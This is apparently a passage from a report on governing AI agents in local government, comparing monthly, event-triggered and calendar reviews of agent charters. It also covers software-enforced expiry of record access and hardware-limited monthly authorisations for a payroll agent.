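More frequent reviews shorten the wait but take more work. In MeriTalk's *Responsible AI in Government* (2026), Alexis Bonnell, a partnership manager at OpenAI, says organisations should update their AI governance policies every month or risk missing new dangers and opportunities. A monthly review would cut the average wait to about 15 days. But a county with 20 agents would then have 240 reviews a year, which would be more than a full-time job if each took one person a day. With that many, reviewers would probably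 start copying the previous month's answers. Bonnell's advice is also about an organisation's policy rather than each agent's charter, and Bonnell works for a company that sells AI.

Having events trigger reviews, the usual suggestion, works only if someone notices the event. A rule that no new model may go live before a review removes the wait for the next scheduled one, and agents that haven't changed don't take up anyone's time. But no single event marks when staff stop reading the letters they approve, or when the public starts using a benefits agent for legal advice. Small changes can also add up to a large one without any of them being big enough to trigger a review.

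Chen and colleagues' payment tests and the outdated AGENTS.md files support checking after a change more than they support any particular review interval. AWS recommends quarterly reviews without comparing them with monthly or yearly ones. IMDA reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but does not report how many mistakes its fortnightly audits found.

Charter reviews could also become a formality. The Forum warns that frequent checkpoints can turn into routine approvals when there are too many to consider carefully. The untouched risk levels and evidence in the Agent Governance Manifest tests may be another sign of this. Neither case involves a charter review, but a manager with many charters to renew in a short time is in much the same position.

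For most agents, it makes sense to rely on triggers and add a calendar review once or twice a year to catch gradual changes. Both are instructed rules for people unless software acts on them, and a busy owner can ignore a calendar reminder. The county's charter could include this clause:

> The agent may read personal records only while this charter is current and the agent is running on the model named here. Otherwise, it answers general questions and refers people with other questions to staff. The charter expires six months after the last signed review.

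A program can check both conditions every time the agent asks for a record. The reduced service matters because people would still need answers if Helen were on leave when the charter expired. A supplier may alter a model without changing its name, and the program would miss that. Running 20 of the stored tests every night would catch some of those changes.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company described in IMDA's framework, uses a stricter version of this idea for its payroll agent. Before each monthly payroll, the human resources director issues a new authorisation that lists the records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the largest total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms, so the agent can't use last month's authorisation to pay this month's salaries. The director could still approve the same figures every month without checking them, but a form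 that highlights changes since the last payroll would make that less likely.
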